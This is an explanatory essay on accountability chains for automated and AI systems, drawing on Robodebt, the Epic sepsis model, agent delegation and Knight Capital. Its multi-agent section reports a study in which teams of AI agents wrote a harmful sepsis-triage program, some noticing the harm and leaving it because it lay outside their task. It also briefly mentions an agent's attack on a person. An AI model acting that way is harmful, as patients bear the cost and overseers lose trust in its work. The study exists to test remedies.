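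The quality-management standard that appeared in October 2026 is for providers. According to the European Parliament's research service, once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt the standard, but an auditor can more easily check a written framework than find out whether a product manager would dare to withdraw a profitable system.

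In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risks at all levels of the organisation. It separates the managers who own a risk from the people who support and monitor them, those who provide independent assurance, and the board-level body that oversees them. Companies must also give these people appropriate resources, such as staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses a weakness of the RACI matrix, which assigns roles but not the resources to carry them out. A risk owner without computing power, for example, cannot test a model. The European Commission treats the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but following it does not bring the presumption of compliance.

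### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved two departments with several layers of named senior officials. It used simple automation without machine learning, so an inventory limited to machine learning would have left it out. Yet by the end of 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the calculation began with a person's annual employment income, taken from tax records. The software spread this income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had not under-reported their earnings. If they could not, it demanded money back. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six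 months of work, then spent six months on benefits and truthfully reported no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The scheme would have treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each.

Social security law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so an annual average could not establish a debt by itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced how the government went ahead with averaging anyway. According to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, analysed the method in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

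Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Staff wrote in one email, quoted by Information Age, that they could not see how such decisions "could be defended in a tribunal or court". The LSJ article reports no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But in January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services its objections. A general manager there forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". His next draft of the briefing for the social services minister, Scott Morrison, no longer mentioned averaging or the need for a change in the law.

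Social Services got the legal point back into the briefing, and Morrison signed it in February. But the proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee on 25 March did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle, and it stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared.

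More warnings followed once the scheme was running. In 2016 and 2017 a tribunal that hears appeals against official decisions repeatedly questioned averaging, and on 8 March 2017 it found the method unlawful. Neither department had a system for reviewing these rulings together, so they had no effect on the scheme as a whole. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging and learned that the department had never obtained any on this use of the method. The Royal Commission found that the permanent head then had work on the advice stopped.

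The next year an outside law firm advised in a draft opinion that the method was not legal. The Canberra Times reported that a branch manager told the inquiry she had passed this on to a deputy secretary, who answered that the scheme was clearly legal. In March 2019 a government lawyer advised that a woman disputing a debt of A$40,000 had a very good chance of winning in court. Human Services dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling. The scheme continued for another eight months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

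Several of these warnings moved up the chain but stopped with people who could ignore or reword them, and who knew that the government was counting on the savings. No one had a deadline for either accepting a warning or explaining in writing why it was wrong. Lawyers Weekly adds that, because the departments did not share their advice, the attorney-general and the office that coordinates government legal work could not see the dispute for much of the scheme's life.

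Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations amount to escalation rules. Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal to the cabinet. A department must finalise draft advice within three months or record why it has not. Senior officials should see tribunal rulings that raise significant legal questions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. Its count excludes the last proposal on the list, which was to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects cabinet documents.

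The Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion, and Holmes thought that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day. Better rules may not have made anyone honest, but they can make dishonesty harder. An official who wants to hide a legal problem can soften a sentence in a summary and call it editing. If the lawyers' original advice must be attached to the proposal, the official has to remove a document that other people expect to see.

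The scheme was supposed to save more than A$1 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for the inquiry, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded more than A$720 million and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. On 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. The first payments to claimants who asked for an individual assessment should arrive in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned averaging. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

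Holding individuals to account proved harder. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled an outside investigation in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and the permanent head of Human Services. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because courts cannot use some of the key admissions made to it, and the remaining evidence would not have proved an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The judge who approved the settlement criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

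### Reporting around the chain

Staff who worked on Robodebt cases could see something was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns in early 2016 with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her director. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with what she had written. Other employees told the inquiry that they had felt silenced, and *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that some left the public service. Taylor had used the chain as an organisation would want, but each step took her closer to people committed to the scheme.

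An organisation therefore needs a route for reporting concerns that avoids the managers responsible for a system. It might lead to the internal auditors or a non-executive director. Large British banks must give a non-executive director the job of protecting their whistleblowing arrangements. A separate route does not help much if managers can find out who used it. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 two years later.

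EU law protects people who report breaches of many European rules, and the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the Act itself. Under the 2019 whistleblower directive, employers with at least 50 workers must have a confidential channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may also go straight to a public authority, and employers may not punish them for reporting. The protection is weaker for someone who thinks a system is harmful but lawful. A clerk at a benefits office, for example, may know that the letters it sends are wrong but not whether they break any law.

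California adopted a more specific rule in 2025 for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Large developers must give staff who assess serious risks an internal channel for anonymous reports, and must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not receive that report.

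Taking a concern to an outside body does not always work either, because that body may depend on the organisation for its facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian government departments, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017. Officials from both departments misled the Ombudsman, which concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. The government then used this finding to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the office to obtain information, and a log of its communications with any department under investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on how departments respond to the Ombudsman.

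## Chains that run through several companies and through AI agents

Most organisations do not build the AI systems they use, so a responsibility chain inside one organisation does not include the supplier. Corven's head of benefits could not have repaired the system, even with the power to switch it off, because only the supplier could correct the update.

### One rejected application

Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants. The software sends each CV and the job description to a large language model, with instructions for scoring the CV. A third company developed the model, and a fourth hosts it on its cloud servers. The software then applies the vendor's rules to the scores and returns a ranked list, and the retailer's recruiter interviews the top 20. A woman who spent three years caring for her father comes 41st and asks why.

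The reason is that the developer replaced the model two weeks earlier, and the new version scores people with gaps in their employment lower. The recruiter sees only the list. The vendor has the scoring instructions, but its software does not record which version of the model produced a score. The developer knows when the version changed but does not know that anyone was using the model to score CVs. The host can show when a request ran.

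Once the EU's high-risk rules apply to recruitment systems in December 2027, the four companies' positions will be roughly these:

| Company | Legal duty | Evidence it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for companies that build on it | Training data, test results, dates of new versions | The model |
| Cloud host | Agree in writing what help it will give the vendor | Records of when and where each request ran | Whether the service runs |
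| Software vendor | Meet the provider's duties for a high-risk system | Scoring instructions, rules and thresholds | All of these, and the choice of model |
| Retailer | Oversee the system and answer for its use of applicants' data | The application, the ranking, what the recruiter did | The settings it has access to, the individual decision, whether to use the software |

The applicant will complain to the retailer, which has the least evidence about how the software arrived at her score. The developer has the most control over the model but no dealings with her. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe this as a general problem in the EU, where the law increasingly settles which organisation must explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and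 outputs but leave out the model version, the instructions, any documents the system looked up, and the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. Without those records, the retailer may be unable to reconstruct the decision even if all four companies want to help.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that most work on accountability looks at one organisation at a time and so misses arrangements like the retailer's. Companies have long used software containing other people's components, but they used to install their own copies, which stayed the same until they replaced them. A company that rents an AI service sends data to the supplier's machines every time it uses the service, and the supplier keeps control of what happens there.

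Each company in such a chain generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps their suppliers and customers, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. It is a particular problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing how a system was built and how people use it. The developer knows the first and the retailer the second, so in many chains nobody can assess the risk properly. Listing suppliers in advance may not solve this, because a chain can vary with the data. For example, software that detects a face in a video may send the image to another company's recognition service, which may trigger an alert in a third company's system. If there is no face, the other two companies are not involved.

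Unequal bargaining power makes the horizon harder to extend. A large AI provider loses little when one customer leaves, but that customer's product may stop working without the provider. Providers can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that let them change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for what it does. Data protection law tends to reinforce this, because it will probably treat the retailer as the controller, the party mainly responsible for the data, and its suppliers as processors that only follow instructions. The EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually influences how the data is used, whatever the contract says, but someone has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

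Cobbe and colleagues base this analysis on earlier research and on how AI services work. They did not measure how often customers fail to trace a fault, and they deliberately offer no concrete remedies.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, whose electronic records system many hospitals use, supplied them with a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic Sepsis Model among documented cases where it was unclear who was responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

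Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the data used to develop it. The test covered about 38,500 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The chance that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

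Epic had the model and its development data, and each hospital had the records showing which of its patients became ill. A hospital could have run Michigan's test before relying on the alerts, without access to the model's inner workings, but it needed statisticians and someone responsible for requesting the test, and many smaller hospitals have neither. Michigan's result also came from a single health system, and the gap between the two sets of figures may partly reflect different definitions of when sepsis begins.

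Epic revised the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also means the hospital helps build the model and is more accountable if it fails.

### What contracts can repair

A customer can try to obtain the missing evidence by contract. The retailer might require the vendor to record the model version, instructions and thresholds behind every ranking and to hand them over within a week of a complaint. It might also ask for 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and a named engineer at the vendor who must help with a serious fault the same day. Developers also need to hear from deployers what their systems do in use, as NTIA's *Ensure Accountability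 Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) points out. In this chain, only the retailer could notice that it has stopped interviewing people who have cared for relatives.

Such terms have limits. The vendor cannot promise 30 days' notice if the developer gives it only ten. A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Notice of a change helps only if someone tests the new version. The rejected applicant normally cannot use the contract to demand the records herself, because it gives rights only to the companies that sign it.

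CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, adds in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes that companies pass information along existing contracts, one link at a time, and show the most sensitive material only to regulators. This is more practical than asking the retailer to negotiate with everyone, but the information stops wherever one company has a weak contract.

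### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one (European Commission, *Article 25*). The vendor in the example became a provider in the third way, by turning a general-purpose system into recruiting software.

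Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check against the AI Act's requirements. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in this assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. The changed system then needs a new assessment.

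Schnurr describes a retailer that bought software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then used it to assess existing staff for promotion, fed it their attendance records and added analysis of video recordings. That retailer has probably become a provider. It is less clear whether the retailer would become one if it only extended the software to all its vacancies, retrained it on the past year's applications, or changed the scoring weights through a menu the vendor supplied. This depends partly on whether the vendor's assessment already covered such changes, so a vendor can influence who must do the next assessment by drafting its own broadly or narrowly. A European hospital that trained a sepsis model on its own patients would face the same uncertainty, and might leave a poorly fitting model alone because improving it could bring a provider's duties.

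Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers. His paper is part of a CERRE project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, though he writes in a personal capacity. The concern is reasonable for a recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise a CV, but weaker for a company that lets the chatbot choose whom to interview.

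The rule can also fail to cover a harmful change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor's recalibration makes its system more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on. Its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. If the first vendor had planned the update in its assessment, there has probably been no substantial modification, so Article 25 does not move any duties.

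Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act for making companies far downstream responsible for training and testing they had no part in, while the original developer escaped responsibility. The current text partly addresses this. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and the 2026 amendments specify that this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. However, a provider avoids this duty if it clearly states that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which a developer of general-purpose AI could do in its standard terms.

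Another paragraph of Article 25 may close some of this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, so on the paragraph's wording the vendor still needs an agreement with the developer. But the developer could refuse, and the vendor would then have to find another model or give up the product.

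### How authority passes from agent to agent

Article 25 assumes that somebody decides to change a system's purpose. Schnurr points out that an AI agent with access to a company's records might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing candidates, without anyone choosing that use. Responsibility becomes even harder to trace when agents delegate. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes systems in which a main agent splits a request into smaller tasks and passes them to specialised agents, often built by other companies. She argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent.

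The retailer's recruiter might ask an agent to arrange 20 interviews. She is allowed to read applications for her own shop and book its meeting rooms. Her agent passes the scheduling to a calendar agent and the identity document checks to an agent that another company runs. Each agent should have less authority than whoever delegated the task to it. The calendar agent needs names and free times but not CVs, and the outside agent needs access to 20 documents for one afternoon. If the main agent shares the recruiter's login, the outside agent can read every application for the shop, and the log will show only that the recruiter opened them.

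Every action should therefore be traceable to a human authorisation that records who gave it, for what task and when it expires. If the trail ends with another agent, the forum has no actor to hold to account. The owner can also use the trail to find which permission to withdraw when something goes wrong. If no agent can have more authority than the person it works for, the recruiter cannot use one to look up salaries that she is not allowed to see herself.

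A trail is less useful if the original permission was vague. A forum can tell from "arrange these interviews" what the recruiter approved, but "deal with recruitment" could cover almost anything, much like the loose instructions behind the OpenClaw agent's attack on Shambaugh.

Singapore has published the most detailed official guidance on these questions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January, is voluntary. It recommends that each agent have its own identity and that organisations record whether it is acting independently or for a particular person. They should also record each delegation of authority, and as a rule no user should give an agent permissions that the user lacks. The framework suggests a division of work along these lines:

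- Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they may reach and how staff escalate problems.
- Product teams design and test the agents, monitor them in use and teach people to use them responsibly.
- Security teams set basic safeguards and regularly try to break them.
- Employees who use agents attend training, follow the rules and report faults promptly.

IMDA addresses outside suppliers mainly through its advice to the deployer. It advises the deployer to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to look for products that log what their agents do and give each agent its own credentials. If a supplier cannot offer enough control, the deployer should reconsider the project or restrict it, for instance by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. This advice is useful for a customer with little bargaining power, because the customer can limit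 its own use of a product without the supplier's consent. Similarly, the drug company MSD by default allows agents that come with outside software to work only within that software, because the vendor is unlikely to have tested them across other companies' systems.

IMDA revised the framework in May. It now recommends that permissions generally be limited to a particular time or session, and that agents not be able to transfer them. A calendar agent would need its own new, narrower permission instead of a copy of the main agent's. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when an agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates agents that create others. One recommendation leaves a gap because it allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent. That is enough only if the supervising agent is tied to a person or a department,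 and a department without a named owner reintroduces the problem of many hands.

### Teams of agents that check less

A perfect record of who delegated what does not ensure that any agent looks at the whole result. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They found that the teams could behave less ethically, even though every member ran on a model trained to behave well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

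In one of their experiments, agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records and had no connection with Epic's model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brought the average to $1,445 even if it treated nobody else. The agents knew both goals and had to sacrifice one. The researchers measured the share of sepsis cases each program caught.

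In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other. The researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and only one and five points for the remaining two.

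Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data from the task, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, borrowing psychologists' term for when each person in an emergency leaves it to others to help. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting statistically for the three behaviours cut the difference to 4. Attempts to fix the problem accounted for more than half of that reduction. Less checking therefore explains only part of the difference, as some teams saw the harm and left it, often because it lay outside the task the manager had given them.

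Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably close it either, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A reporting requirement cannot help if nobody runs the test that would reveal a problem.

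Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file, including other coders' files. Teams with a lead scored 26 points higher than ordinary teams, although the effect was uneven with two of the models. A written safety specification from the manager added 15 points on its own. It seems to have made each coder more cautious, though the teams did not test more. Using both measures added 32 points and was the only remedy that worked reliably with every model.

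The evidence is weaker outside this task. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of it for only one model. Combining the lead and the specification still helped most. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's teams above the single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. The AI model that read the sepsis transcripts also had access to each program's results, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

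The study is limited evidence about human organisations, although its safety lead closely resembles Thompson's overseer with a designated duty. The resemblance is partly built in, because Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion from research on people, and language models learn from human writing. The agents also had no careers to protect and no minister counting on the savings, and the lead could rewrite a colleague's work without an argument, which few safety officers can do. Nor would a named lead necessarily have stopped Robodebt, where several senior officials knew about the legal problem and kept it quiet.

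In the experiment, the same model, with the same training, behaved differently when it had one-eighth of the job, so bad character cannot explain the difference. Character is difficult to rule out in studies of people. An organisation of entirely conscientious people could plausibly fail in the same way, but testing this would require an experiment with human teams, some with a safety lead and some without.

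## Points at which a system can be stopped or changed

The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment could fix the problems it found because it could edit any file before the program went into use. People in a responsibility chain need the same kind of opportunity to correct problems. A manager has no real oversight of the system if they first hear of a wrong suspension when the claimant telephones and they have no way to restore the payment.

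*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of intervention: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. A person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Corven's head of benefits could see that action was necessary but didn't have enough control to take it.

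### Four times to intervene

Intervention points differ mainly in when they occur. Before release, someone can refuse to put a system or a new version into use. During use, someone can approve or reject single actions, or pause or stop the whole system. Afterwards, someone can reverse decisions the system has already made, or withdraw it for good.

Testing before release covers the whole system, but only on cases that somebody thought to include. A clerk who approves suspensions one at a time sees real cases but may miss a pattern across them. Each of 40 suspensions might look plausible to her even though all 40 claimants are seasonal workers. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which uses data from days or weeks. Systemic oversight can reveal the pattern among the seasonal workers, but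 only after some letters have gone out.

Stopping a system limits the damage from faults that nobody foresaw or caught in review. Whether the damage can then be reversed depends on the kind of harm. An office that suspended a claimant's payments can later pay what it owes her, but it cannot undo her eviction for missed rent. The harder an action is to undo, the more an organisation has to rely on approval beforehand.

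AI agents can remove some of these opportunities. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, a short essay, notes that organisations usually assign responsibility at identifiable decision points, and that an agent may combine several of them. The retailer's agent in the last section might read applications, rank them, book interviews and reject everyone else in a single run. The recruiter would see the result only after the rejections had been sent. The designer has to put a pause back in, most obviously before the agent sends anything to an applicant.

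### Specifying an intervention point

"Staff can intervene at any time" does not tell anyone what to do on a Monday morning. A usable specification gives the trigger, the authorised person, the technical means, the time allowed, the safe state, the fallback and who may restart the system. At Aldmere the four specifications might look like this:

| | New version | Single suspension | Stop during use | Reversal |
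|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Supplier offers an update | System marks a claim | Ten complaints in a day, or twice the usual number of suspensions | Owner confirms a fault |
| Authorised person | Head of benefits | Clerk | Head of benefits, deputy or duty manager | Head of benefits |
| Technical means | Update runs on a test copy first | Letter needs the clerk's confirmation | Switch that blocks new suspensions and unsent letters | List of affected claims and a command to reinstate them |
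| Time allowed | Ten working days | One working day | One hour | Two working days |
| Safe state | Old version stays in use | Payment continues | All undecided claims stay in payment | Claims return to their earlier status |
| Fallback | Old version | A colleague assesses the claim | Clerks assess claims by hand | Emergency payments by hand |
| Authority to restart | Head of benefits, after new tests | Team leader, with new evidence | Director of services, after tests on the faulty cases | Team leader, claim by claim |

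A system's safe state is the condition in which it does least harm once it has stopped, and this is not always "off". A lift should stop at a floor with its doors open. If a hospital switches off a sepsis alarm that nurses rely on, the ward is safe only once someone starts checking patients by hand. An agent that stops after cancelling an interview but before booking the new one leaves the applicant with no interview, so it should either finish the rebooking or restore the original interview before stopping. At Aldmere, stopping the system does nothing for people whose payments the office has already suspended, so reversal needs its own specification.

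### The timing condition

A stop is in time if it satisfies this condition:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to serious harm

If harm builds up at a steady rate, the loss is roughly:

rate of harm × (detection time + decision time + action time)

The two benefits offices each sent 40 wrong letters a day, Aldmere for two working days and Corven for 25 working days. If benefits are paid every two weeks and the next payment is due on the Friday of the following week, Aldmere has time to reinstate its 80 claimants before any of them misses a payment, but Corven can't do the same for its 1,000.

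Measuring separately the time taken to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the system shows an organisation where to spend its money. Corven noticed the fault as quickly as Aldmere did, and stopping the system takes a minute in either office. Corven spent the other 23 days waiting for a decision. If better monitoring had found the fault on Monday morning, Corven would still have had to wait for the same committee meeting, and the same thousand letters would have gone out.

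The condition becomes harder to meet as an organisation uses AI for more decisions. The Stanford essay asks which of an institution's means of accountability would grow if its use of AI increased a hundredfold. Under the formula, if the number of decisions rises a hundredfold and the error rate stays the same, the same delay causes a hundred times the loss. An organisation that reacted quickly enough in a pilot can therefore fail the condition after a national launch, even if it reacts just as quickly.

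The formula holds only when harm accumulates at a steady rate. A single wrong drug dose can cause serious harm at once, too soon for any stop to prevent it, so only prior approval or a fixed limit on the dose will help. Where serious harm takes seconds or minutes, a person may be too slow to intervene, and the stop has to be automatic. The owner is then accountable for the threshold that triggers it.

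### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The software involved no AI, but an AI system could produce the same kind of fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg for a new trading programme. They meant to delete the old code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check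 the work. When the market opened, that server started filling orders without tracking when they were complete. It made about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

The first warnings came almost an hour and a half before trading began at 9.30. From about 8.01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

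When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen did not display limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight left its technology team to look for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

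Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved strangely, and no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders. The SEC concluded that the company needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect".

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. This is only an estimate, because the loss depended on the prices of the shares Knight had not meant to trade as well as on time. If the failed repair sped up the losses, Knight lost less than the average in the first five minutes.

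An automatic stop could have kept Knight's losses far below the $51 million it would have lost even with a prompt human decision. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million for every second. If the position grew evenly, it passed the account's $2 million limit in the first second. At the overall rate of loss, about seven cents per dollar of position, blocking orders at that limit would have kept the loss to about $140,000. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

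Knight had most of the 45 minutes to decide what to do, and spent that time looking for the cause, since people naturally want to understand a fault before they act on it. The staff could have disconnected the router without knowing about Power Peg. They needed only to see that an account was far over its limit, and to have a rule that this was enough reason to disconnect.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. The company corrected that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the regulator's first case under its market access rule.

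### Why people leave the switch alone

Stop controls are fairly cheap to install, but people often do not use them. One reason is that nothing is ready to replace the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against 40 algorithms, includes the case of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. Users reported harmful advice from Tessa shortly after the association had dismissed its helpline staff. The association did shut Tessa down, but it no longer had the helpline staff to take over.

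A manual fallback needs enough people, and someone should work out in advance how long they can keep going. If Aldmere receives 150 claims a day and its clerks can assess 110 by hand, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 200 after a working week. The head of benefits can plan for that by borrowing staff or assessing people with no other income first. If she does not know the figures, she may keep a faulty system running because she fears a collapse that would not have happened for a month. The clerks also need practice. After two years of confirming a machine's suggestions, some may have forgotten how to assess a claim, and new ones may never have learned.

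Going back to the previous version of the software is often quicker than handing the work to people, provided the old version still works. Knight Capital went back to its old code on seven servers and made the problem worse, because nobody had tested what that code would now do. An organisation that rents its model may also find that the supplier has retired the old version.

Unclear authority also delays a stop. A technician who is unsure whether she may disconnect a system will look for someone senior, who will want to know the cause. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. A written rule naming several people who may each stop the system alone solves most of these problems.

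Stopping a system makes sense when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by the harm that stopping would prevent, exceeds the harm that stopping would cause. Suppose that disconnecting for half an hour would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business, while waiting another five minutes would have cost about $51 million if the fault was real. Disconnecting was then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above about 4%, so stops could have been justified even if most of them turned out to be false alarms.

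The person deciding whether to stop a system faces different risks than the company does. If she stops it and nothing is wrong, everyone knows what was lost and who ordered the stop, whereas if she waits and the fault is real, she shares the blame with everyone else who waited. An organisation can correct for this by stating beforehand that stopping at the agreed threshold is the right decision, whatever the cause turns out to be. It can also make stops less disruptive, for instance by letting staff restrict a system to a tenth of its usual volume while they investigate.

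Pressure to keep the service running is harder to remove, because it often comes from the people who would have to remove it. Ministers were counting on Robodebt's savings. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, and its customers would have noticed at once if it had disconnected. The most useful protection is probably to give someone whose targets do not depend on the system's output the power to stop it.

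### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act separates the duty to provide a stop from the duty to use it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output of. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no maximum time for the halt and doesn't define the safe state, so the provider has to work out both for each system.

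The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Deployers may not act on any match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

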